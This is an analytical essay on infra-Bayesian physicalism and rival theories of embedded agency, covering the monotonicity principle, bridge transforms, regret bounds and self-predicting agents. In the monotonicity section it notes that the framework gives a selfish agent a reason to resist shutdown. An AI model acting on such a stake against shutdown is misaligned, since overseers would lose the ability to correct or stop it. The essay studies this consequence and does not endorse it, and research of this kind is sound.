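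The answer to the towel problem is also informal. Without a rule that produces pixels, a hypothesis can't make an exception for a black image without adding a lot of complexity. This argument is persuasive for any prior that measures complexity in physical terms. It would be weaker for a prior that let a hypothesis refer to G and its inputs with a short description, since "when G receives a black image" could then be a short condition.

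The formula for choosing a policy matters more when the agent compares theories of its origins. A hypothesis can assign any probability, including zero, to the universe running the agent, and the agent's policy affects its losses only where the universe runs it. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the universe runs the agent with probability 0.8 under the first and 0.01 under the second. An action that saves one unit of loss whenever the first hypothesis is true and the agent exists saves 0.4 units on average. The corresponding action for the second hypothesis saves 0.005. The agent therefore acts as if the first hypothesis were 80 times as likely as the second, which is the credit a theory should get for explaining the agent's existence.

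Kosoy and Appel add that hypotheses under which the universe runs the agent on nearly every possible history usually have little influence too, because no policy changes the loss much if nearly all histories occur anyway. They acknowledge exceptions, such as losses that depend only on the agent's actions, but consider them contrived.

Simulators lose the advantage of a shorter bridge rule, and Kosoy and Appel expect that a defense against them based on consensus among hypotheses is possible. Kosoy also conjectures an agreement theorem, under which physicalists in the same universe who see the same evidence from different positions would reach the same conclusions. If this holds, an AI could not become convinced that it was in a simulation while the people around it had good reason to think otherwise. Neither the defense nor the theorem has a proof.

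Infra-Bayesian physicalism only partly handles Soares's thermometer example. A physicalist hypothesis can describe the computer, its temperature and the mechanism that destroys the prizes. But the formula compares the actions that G might output while holding the code of G fixed, so it doesn't compare a hotter and a cooler way of computing the same action unless the agent can choose between them by an earlier action.

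## What physicalism demands of preferences, and what it has not proved

The bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't. This limit on a physicalist agent's knowledge also restricts its preferences. The agent's loss must never go up when the universe runs more programs, a requirement Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Kosoy told Filan that the principle was "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework.

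### From what the agent can know to what it can want

A physical state leaves open a set α of computational universes, and the smaller α is, the more programs the universe runs. By Proposition 2.4 of the 2021 account, if a weighting is in the transform, then so is any weighting made by moving some of its weight to smaller sets α that still contain the true outputs.

Kosoy explains that any description of the world may be coarse. A theory stated in terms of quantum fields may leave out something smaller, which could be running programs that the theory doesn't mention. A finer description is always possible, so the agent can never rule out such programs.

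Suppose an agent wants the universe not to run a program that simulates someone in pain. It assigns a loss of 10 if the universe runs the program and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the transform still allows for the universe running the program somewhere, so the worst-case loss is always 10. The agent judges policies by their worst case, so it has no reason to prevent the simulation.

Proposition 3.1 makes this general. For any loss function L, define

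L_max(y, α) = the largest value of L(y, α′) over all α′ ⊆ α that contain y.

L and L_max have the same worst-case expected loss under the transform. L_max never increases when the universe runs more programs, so Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the same of L from the start.

### Two rooms

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room or being in a green one. The universe can run the agent in neither room, in only one of them, or in both. The principle requires "neither" to be the worst case and "both" the best, with ties allowed, but it doesn't rank the red room against the green one.

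We can add some numbers for an agent that enjoys the red room and finds the green room agonizing:

| Rooms on which the universe runs the agent | Loss the agent would choose | L_max |
|---|---|---|
| Red only | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 4 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |

The agent would choose nonexistence over existing only in the green room, but L_max makes the two outcomes equally bad. It also makes the agent indifferent to whether a second copy of it suffers in the green room while the first enjoys the red one.

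For a selfish agent, then, death is the worst possible outcome (with the outputs of all programs held fixed), and an extra copy never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel point out that this gives such an agent a reason to resist being shut down. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Such an agent can never count the creation of a separate world as a harm, however much the inhabitants suffer, because it must treat any world as at least as good as nothing.

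### Can one live with the principle?

People can easily imagine lives and worlds they consider worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses. The one they find most plausible is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and it took people centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special.

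This may explain where our preferences come from, but an AI built on the theory still couldn't share them. It also fits poorly with another of Kosoy's conjectures, that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on one type. Kosoy's best guess is that this type is physicalist. If both ideas are right, people who became wise enough would stop thinking that some lives are worse than death, which is hard to believe.

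Kosoy later developed this response into a proposal for "transcartesian" agents. Every hypothesis of such an AI must specify how the physical state determines the user's actions and observations, so the AI's losses can depend on what happens to the user without any monotonicity requirement. But this brings back a bridge rule for the user, along with its complexity penalty. The AI might believe that it is in a simulation when a physicalist would not. Kosoy argues that this isn't an alignment problem, because the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. That argument assumes that the user reasons like a Cartesian learner with a simplicity prior. Even if the user does, simulators could exploit a mistake that the user and the AI share.

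Another response relies on uncertainty about death. Every death is the agent's first, so an agent with an open-minded prior gives some weight to hypotheses under which its experiences continue. It may then rank death above the worst outcome. On this view, someone who prefers death to torture has an ordinary physicalist's values and a prior biased against death being final. But a person can be convinced that death is the end and still prefer it to torture, and it seems wrong to describe this as a hidden belief in an afterlife. The response also doesn't address the extra world full of suffering, since creating that world involves no one's death.

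One could also accept the principle. A reader suggested that the human preference for nonexistence is a side effect of how evolution made our ancestors avoid severe threats, and that an ideally designed mind wouldn't have it. This may be true, but a preference isn't mistaken just because it began as a side effect.

Kosoy and Appel think that if an AI learned its user's losses and then pursued the monotone version of them, the outcome would probably be close to the best one for the user. The AI would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but if those are the only options, something has already gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them bad, though it would usually have no incentive to. They mention an exception in which an AI serving several users gives each a separate world, and Alice's world contains atrocities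 against Bob.

The argument about destruction does not cover choices between risks. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 50 to the destruction of everything, 90 to a future of universal torment, and 100 to the worst possible future. Two policies differ only in that one carries a 1% risk of destruction and the other a 1% risk of torment. The user would choose the risk of destruction. The AI assumes the worst continuation whenever a history breaks off, so it assigns destruction a loss of 100 and chooses the risk of torment. An AI could face choices like this while things were still going well.

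### Giving up monotonicity

The remaining response is that the formalism is flawed. Kosoy and Appel mention an easy repair, which is to keep only the maximal members of the transform (those under which the universe runs as little computation as the hypothesis allows) and their mixtures.

In the example of the lamp and the machine that controls it, the original transform allows the probability that the universe runs the program to be anything from 0.7 to 1. After the repair, that probability is exactly 0.7. If running the program has a loss of 10, the worst-case expected loss is 7 instead of 10, so the agent has a reason to prefer this machine to one that certainly runs the program.

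But if the machine runs the program every time, a finer description that includes its memory chip raises the probability from 0.7 to 1 and the expected loss from 7 to 10. The finer description is consistent with the coarse one, yet it contains a possibility that the coarse one excluded. This can't happen under the original transform, because refining a hypothesis can only narrow down which programs the universe might be running (Propositions 2.9 and 2.10). Kosoy and Appel expected the repair to interfere with learning, presumably because a limit on losses that the agent derived from a true but coarse hypothesis might turn out to be false.

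An edit to the 2021 account nevertheless links to a way of avoiding monotonicity closely related to this repair. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025 with mathematics by Kosoy, sets it out in full. The new operation, the conservative bridge transform, takes the maximal members of the original transform and applies every substitution of outputs to them, deleting any weight for which the new outputs fall outside α. It then adds all mixtures of the results, and all versions of these with less weight. Kosoy describes the idea as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

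The resulting hypotheses must still satisfy some constraints. A hypothesis can't make a confident prediction of a program's output unless the universe runs that program. If one program's output determines whether the universe runs another, the universe must run the first. But a hypothesis can now imply that the universe doesn't run a particular program, and the agent in the two rooms can keep the losses it would have chosen. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform can produce every hypothesis that meets the constraints, and that mixtures and intersections of such hypotheses also meet them. It treats these properties as weak evidence that the definition is natural.

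According to a footnote, the new transform doesn't respect refinement either. The footnote's example has only one possible physical state and two computational universes. An agent that doesn't know which universe is correct concludes with certainty that physics and computation are unconnected. If it learns which one is correct, it concludes with certainty that the physical world determines which one is correct. So the 2025 theory has the defect that Kosoy and Appel had expected to damage learning, and no theorem yet shows how serious the damage is.

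Kosoy also thinks the monotonicity principle is still partly true of learning. An agent can learn that the universe is running a program, but it can't become confident that the universe isn't running it. An agent that wants to prevent a simulation of someone in pain can now act on that wish, but it may never get good evidence that it has succeeded.

### What was open in 2021, and what has changed

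Kosoy reviewed the original account about a year later and found it largely up to date. Kosoy had found no new problems with the framework, but had spent most of the year on regret bounds for non-physicalist agents and made little progress on physicalism's open problems. The conflict between monotonicity and human preferences remained the strongest objection, and every solution Kosoy knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

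The 2021 account contains no proofs of regret bounds. Kosoy described to Filan what a simple one might look like. If the agent can learn which universe it is in by performing an experiment that requires giving up almost nothing, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a computation that the agent can run while giving up almost nothing.

Kosoy has since proposed a formal definition of learning for physicalists in which the agent learns about mathematics. It does not require learning about the physical world in general, because some mistakes there are permanent. During training, a learner runs computations on a simulator, without outside observations, and writes a program that a controller then runs in the world. The learner succeeds if its average regret goes to zero as the computing time available for training grows. This would be enough for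 the agent to approximate the best plan for its prior over physical worlds, but not to correct a bad prior.

The definition ignores side effects of the computations the learner runs on its simulator, including any harm to people it simulates in enough detail to matter. Kosoy's reason is that learning usually requires unlimited experiments, which an agent that worried about side effects couldn't perform. This exception is awkward for a theory that attaches all value to computations. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests a similar exception, under which the agent would ignore such harm on a single trusted computer.

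Defining learning does not prove that any agent can learn. The same work calls the missing connection to learning theory the "biggest hole" in physicalism, and lists a suitable notion of regret and the regret bounds as future work.

Regret bounds were also supposed to justify the fairness condition, by which an agent takes responsibility only for what it does on real memories. That justification is still missing, and Kosoy's definition of learning uses a different condition. It assumes that the learner follows a given policy only where the learner is connected to a working simulator and controller. The definition also accepts a policy that is close to a good one, because agents can make random choices, and if the universe runs enough copies of an agent, some copy will almost certainly make even a very unlikely choice.

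Kosoy has sketched a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that can look up outputs in two computational universes, the true one and an alternative, and must decide whether the physical world rules out the alternative. It can rule out the alternative only if it has looked up at least one output on which the two universes differ. The program also receives random bits and "ambiguous" bits, and the ambiguous bits supply the Knightian uncertainty. The sketch is an example of what a prior might look like, and Kosoy gives no theorems about how agents using it would behave.

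The 2021 theorems also assume finite sets of programs and physical states. Kosoy found that the usual topological structure isn't enough to extend the bridge transform to infinitely many programs, and in January 2023 wrote up a new kind of space to do this. Permitted maps between these spaces are local, meaning that each part of the output depends on finitely many parts of the input, and each part of the input affects finitely many parts of the output. The proofs published in 2025 are still for finite sets, although according to the text, everything should generalize smoothly.

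The most progress has been on quantum mechanics, through the theorems in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Kosoy's approach leaves the correlations between measurable quantities uncertain, and decisions depend on the correlations under which the universe runs as few computations as possible. In the original theory this follows from monotonicity, because running fewer computations is always the worst case. An agent with other preferences might have a different worst case. Kosoy notes that the conservative transform can also translate physical theories into hypotheses, but this doesn't show that the quantum theorems hold for agents whose losses aren't monotone.

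There seems to have been no comparable progress on losses that depend on a theory involving chance, such as the loss of an agent that uses such a theory to define "diamond".

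## Rival accounts of which embedded agency problems remain open

Infra-Bayesian physicalism takes on problems that other researchers had already listed. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant name seven that an agent faces when it tries to model a world larger than itself:

- realizability and the grain of truth
- logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs
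- high-level models, which describe tables and chairs instead of particles
- multi-level models, which connect descriptions at different levels of detail
- ontological crises, in which something the agent values turns out to be missing from its better theories
- naturalized induction
- anthropic reasoning, which deals with how many copies of oneself exist

They treat decision theory separately, along with the problem of trusting a successor more capable than oneself.

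### Who has called anything solved?

Leike and colleagues claim "a formal and general solution to the full grain of truth problem". Demski and Garrabrant largely accept this, calling reflective oracles "a very general solution", but add that agents built on them have several major limitations. For example, the agents need unlimited processing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs.

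For logical uncertainty, the claims are weaker. Garrabrant helped invent logical induction, but the survey calls it only "an early attempt" at a version of Solomonoff induction that covers mathematics. Demski and Garrabrant also connect logical uncertainty to realizability. No computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable prior over mathematics contains no correct hypothesis. If a reasoner keeps updating such a prior on proved theorems, its beliefs can swing wildly instead of settling.

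Kosoy and Appel therefore don't contradict the survey when they say that these two theories leave central problems open. Kosoy also made one of the most sweeping claims of success, saying on AXRP in 2021 that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" like Newcomb's problem, then narrowing this to "at least a very large class" of them.

### One problem or several?

Demski and Garrabrant list realizability and naturalized induction as separate problems, but Kosoy sees non-realizability as the normal condition of an embedded agent and the source of both. On AXRP, Kosoy summed up the argument from limited computing power by saying that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Kosoy applied the same point to agents that reason about improving themselves and to agents whose world contains something that can predict them.

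Kosoy argues that an agent that thinks of itself as part of the universe is by definition in the non-realizable setting, because it can't have a full description of something larger than itself. Kosoy concludes that naturalized induction requires infra-Bayesianism.

"By definition" is too strong. A few lines of code can specify a Game of Life grid of any size, and a program can contain its own source code. A small agent may therefore hold a complete description of a large world, though it can't calculate everything the description implies. The argument is incomplete without a premise about computing power, which the longer version includes.

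Giving up realizability also isn't enough to locate the agent, which takes the bridge transform as well.

### Robots that the world can copy

Kosoy has another argument against Bayesian learning, which applies even when the physical world is simple and fully realizable. Suppose the environment can copy robots, and each copy keeps the original's memories. A robot in state A moves to state B. A robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B.

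If we start with one robot in A, after two steps half the robots remember ABA and half remember ABB. After three steps there are three robots, with the histories ABAB, ABBA and ABBB, so two thirds of them remember starting with ABB. An ordinary hypothesis gives ABB a single probability, which can't be both one half and two thirds.

The share continues to 3/5 and 5/8 and settles near 0.618. Kosoy first presented this example as a failure of Bayesianism, then corrected that claim. When robots like these have finitely many states and no choices to make, a Bayesian hypothesis can describe what they see in the long run.

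The difficulty returns when the robots can choose. Suppose they have three actions:

- "Shuffle" puts each robot in A or B with equal probability.
- "Double A" turns each robot in A into two and leaves the robots in B alone.
- "Double B" does the reverse.

If the robots alternate between shuffling and doubling A, two thirds of them remember that the last shuffle put them in A. If they alternate between shuffling and doubling B, only one third do. The apparent result of a shuffle therefore depends on what the robots do afterwards. An ordinary reinforcement learning environment can't represent this, because its observations depend only on earlier actions.

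Kosoy treats the case like Newcomb's problem. In the proposed hypothesis, Murphy chooses a moment, guesses the robots' policy up to then, and draws one history at random from the resulting population. The agent then lives through that history and receives the maximum reward if it ever departs from the guessed policy. This hypothesis is true of the average robot at every moment. If the robots learn it, their average reward in the long run should be at least close to the best the hypothesis guarantees. The same reasoning works for any fixed way of weighting the robots, so using the theory doesn't require settling how to count minds.

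This approach to anthropic reasoning is promising but still a sketch. Kosoy hadn't checked whether the guarantee matches the best average reward the robots could achieve, and said only that Bayesian learners probably can't learn such environments. The argument also targets hypotheses that leave out the agent's policy, but some Bayesian hypotheses include it.

### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, keeps the grain-of-truth assumption and has the agent predict its own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that assigns probabilities to the agent's actions, observations and rewards. The agent updates its weights on these universes by Bayes' rule after each action and each observation. To choose an action, it computes what the mixture predicts conditional on each action it could take.

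If the true universe has positive prior weight, the agent's forecasts of its entire future converge to the true probabilities with probability one (Theorem 3.11), so the agent also learns to predict itself. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that the true universe depends on the agent, because changing the prior can change the policy, and the policy is part of the universe the agent is trying to learn. We therefore can't guarantee a grain of truth by specifying the true universe and then adding it to the prior.

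They solve this with an oracle for the predictor itself. Each query tests whether the mixture assigns probability greater than p to a particular next bit after a given history. The definition is circular because the mixture ranges over programs that may query the same oracle, but they prove that a consistent oracle exists (Theorem 5.16). The answer may be random when the probability is exactly p, as with a reflective oracle, but this oracle doesn't fill in the missing probability of programs that never halt, as a reflective oracle does.

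In exchange, each program must set a limit on its queries before it produces each bit. The agents can't plan perfectly under this limit, so they plan approximately, and they look further ahead and become more accurate as time passes. A universe that contains several such agents is still in their hypothesis class (Theorem 5.31), which gives each of them a grain of truth about itself and the others. The agents must all share a prior as well as an oracle.

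Meulemans and colleagues also give a version with reflective oracles, which allows different priors and unlimited planning. Wyeth and colleagues separately use reflective oracles to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, but it keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the environment.

Because each universe fixes the agent's policy, it could describe the copied robots, for example by specifying that robots which go on to double A usually remember landing in A. That doesn't show that the agent would act well in such a world.

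### Why these agents cooperate with a twin

Joining the two sets of beliefs affects what the agent does. Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that may be running the same program. As before, each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent assigns probability 0.45 to both cooperating, 0.45 to both defecting, and 0.05 to each of the two mixed outcomes.

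If the agent conditions on its own cooperation, the chance that the other cooperates is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675. If it conditions on defecting, that chance falls to 0.1, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/4 = 0.325. The agent therefore cooperates. An agent that doesn't treat its own action as evidence thinks the other has a one-half chance of cooperating, whichever action it considers. It values cooperation at 0.375 and defection at 0.625, so it defects. With these payoffs, the first agent cooperates whenever it thinks the two moves match with probability above two thirds.

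In evidential decision theory, an agent picks the action that would be the best news about the world. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this suits an embedded agent, because the agent's decision is part of the universe rather than an intervention from outside it.

Theorem 5.36 shows that a simplicity prior also connects an agent's policy with its environment in this way. If a player's program is 1,000 bits long, describing a universe in which both players run it takes only slightly more, whereas describing one with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. The agent therefore gives a twin far more weight than any one unrelated opponent of the same complexity. But much simpler opponents also have a lot of weight, so the theorem doesn't show that the probability of a match will exceed two thirds.

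An infra-Bayesian agent can also cooperate with an exact twin. With the Nirvana trick, it can treat the twin as a perfect predictor and compare a payoff of 3/4 if both cooperate to 1/4 if both defect.

### Does self-prediction answer the objections?

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't answer the objection about computability. Their agents are uncomputable, and so are some of the universes the agents must consider. The researchers expect that any practical approximation will probably lose the grain of truth, and they also list the shared oracle as a limitation.

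The objection about physical location also stands. A universe in this framework is a distribution over one agent's history of actions and observations. The program that generates this distribution may simulate physics internally, but it still needs a bridge rule to produce that history.

The framework makes some progress on the agent's mortality. With the new oracle, a universe can stop producing output, and the agent can interpret this as its own death. This only partly resolves AIXI's anvil problem, though, because Meulemans and colleagues set aside cases in which the environment changes the agent's policy. Safe self-modification also remains open.

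They acknowledge that an ordinary agent can behave the same way if it is given a single environment made from the mixture's conditional forecasts. Kosoy and Appel made a similar concession about selfish physicalists. In both cases, the new framework changes which beliefs come naturally to an agent more than it changes which behavior is possible.

### Knowing one's own action

Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show why self-knowledge can lead an agent to choose badly. Their agent knows its own source code and that of its world, in which it receives whatever amount it takes. It looks for a proof that one option pays more, and takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better.

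An agent choosing between $5 and $10 takes the $5 if it proves the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The first half is then true, and so is the second, because its condition is false. The agent can verify that a proof of the statement would make it true, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

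Meulemans and colleagues avoid such reasoning by keeping the agent uncertain of its next action. Its mixture gives every history positive probability, so it can always condition on taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant had warned that this may not be enough. They describe an agent that expects to go right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it would be insane and much else would go wrong. The agent therefore always goes left for a bad reason.

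An agent in the new framework can also get stuck, as it can with the dogmatic priors in matching pennies. Here it gets stuck because it takes any departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an equilibrium in which each responds optimally to beliefs that its experience doesn't contradict. But they also prove that, in any environment, every combination of deterministic policies is such an equilibrium for some beliefs (Proposition 4.29). Without exploration, we can therefore infer little from the convergence result about how well the agents do.

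### What each approach has proved

The table shows the best support each approach offers on six problems. "Infra-Bayesianism" includes physicalism, and "self-prediction" refers to the framework of Meulemans and colleagues.

| Problem | Reflective oracles | Logical induction | Infra-Bayesianism | Self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A world larger than the agent | Theorem, with an uncomputable oracle | Theorem for prediction, with no dates | Theorem, given a true partial hypothesis | Theorem, with an uncomputable oracle |
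| Self-prediction | Theorem | Theorem | Informal argument | Theorem |
| Logical uncertainty | Nothing | Theorem | Informal argument | Nothing |
| Good action | Theorem, with exploration | Nothing, though Oesterheld and colleagues have a theorem for a variant | Theorem, if the agent can recover from mistakes | Theorem, relative to the agent's own beliefs |
| Location in physics | Nothing | Nothing | Theorem on what a hypothesis implies, but not on learning it | Nothing |
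| Values across ontologies | Nothing | Nothing | Informal argument | Nothing |

The oracle entries in the first row cover worlds that contain the agent and many similar agents, but nothing in those worlds computes the oracle's answers.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that everything people care about seems to exist only in high-level models, which may be why our values survive when our theories of physics change. Physicalism attaches losses to computations for a similar purpose, but the monotonicity principle in its original version excludes many human preferences. In the self-prediction framework, an agent receives rewards along with its observations, so it has no values that a new theory of physics could disrupt.

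### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a solution. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains that nobody could run a theorist's model. The theorist replies that the purpose is to understand something that also occurs in models people can run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but add that an assumption that makes a model intractable can also make it too unlike what it is meant to explain.

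By this standard, reflective oracles explain how randomness can make mutual prediction consistent, but they can't explain logical uncertainty, because the agents that use them have none. Meulemans and colleagues defend their own oracle similarly, comparing it to a neural network that has learned to forecast how agents interact without simulating an endless chain of predictions. Kosoy wants formal guarantees for learners whose world is more complex than any of their hypotheses, and an uncomputable oracle doesn't provide these even if its predictions are consistent.

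The parties also disagree about which choices are rational. On AXRP, Kosoy objected that evidential decision theory fails at counterfactual mugging, where a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent disposed to pay gains $499,950 on average. But an agent that has seen heads and conditions on it will refuse, since paying can no longer gain it anything. An infra-Bayesian agent can pay, because its update rule keeps track of the branches that didn't happen.

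Meulemans and colleagues leave aside theories in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance, because these are hard to formalize in their setting. Demski and Garrabrant think such theories do well on many problems, but question whether an agent's smaller, earlier self could choose the policy. An agent with two actions and ten possible observations has 1,024 possible policies. Partial hypotheses let the agent leave much of the future undescribed, but it still has to compare these policies.

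A more factual disagreement concerns what happens when the grain of truth condition is slightly violated. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether the benefits of self-prediction would fade gradually. Kosoy said on AXRP that realistic environments aren't ergodic, so the known guarantees for Bayesians with false priors don't apply. Neither side has a theorem about the case that matters most here, a computable agent whose model of itself and its neighbors is nearly right.
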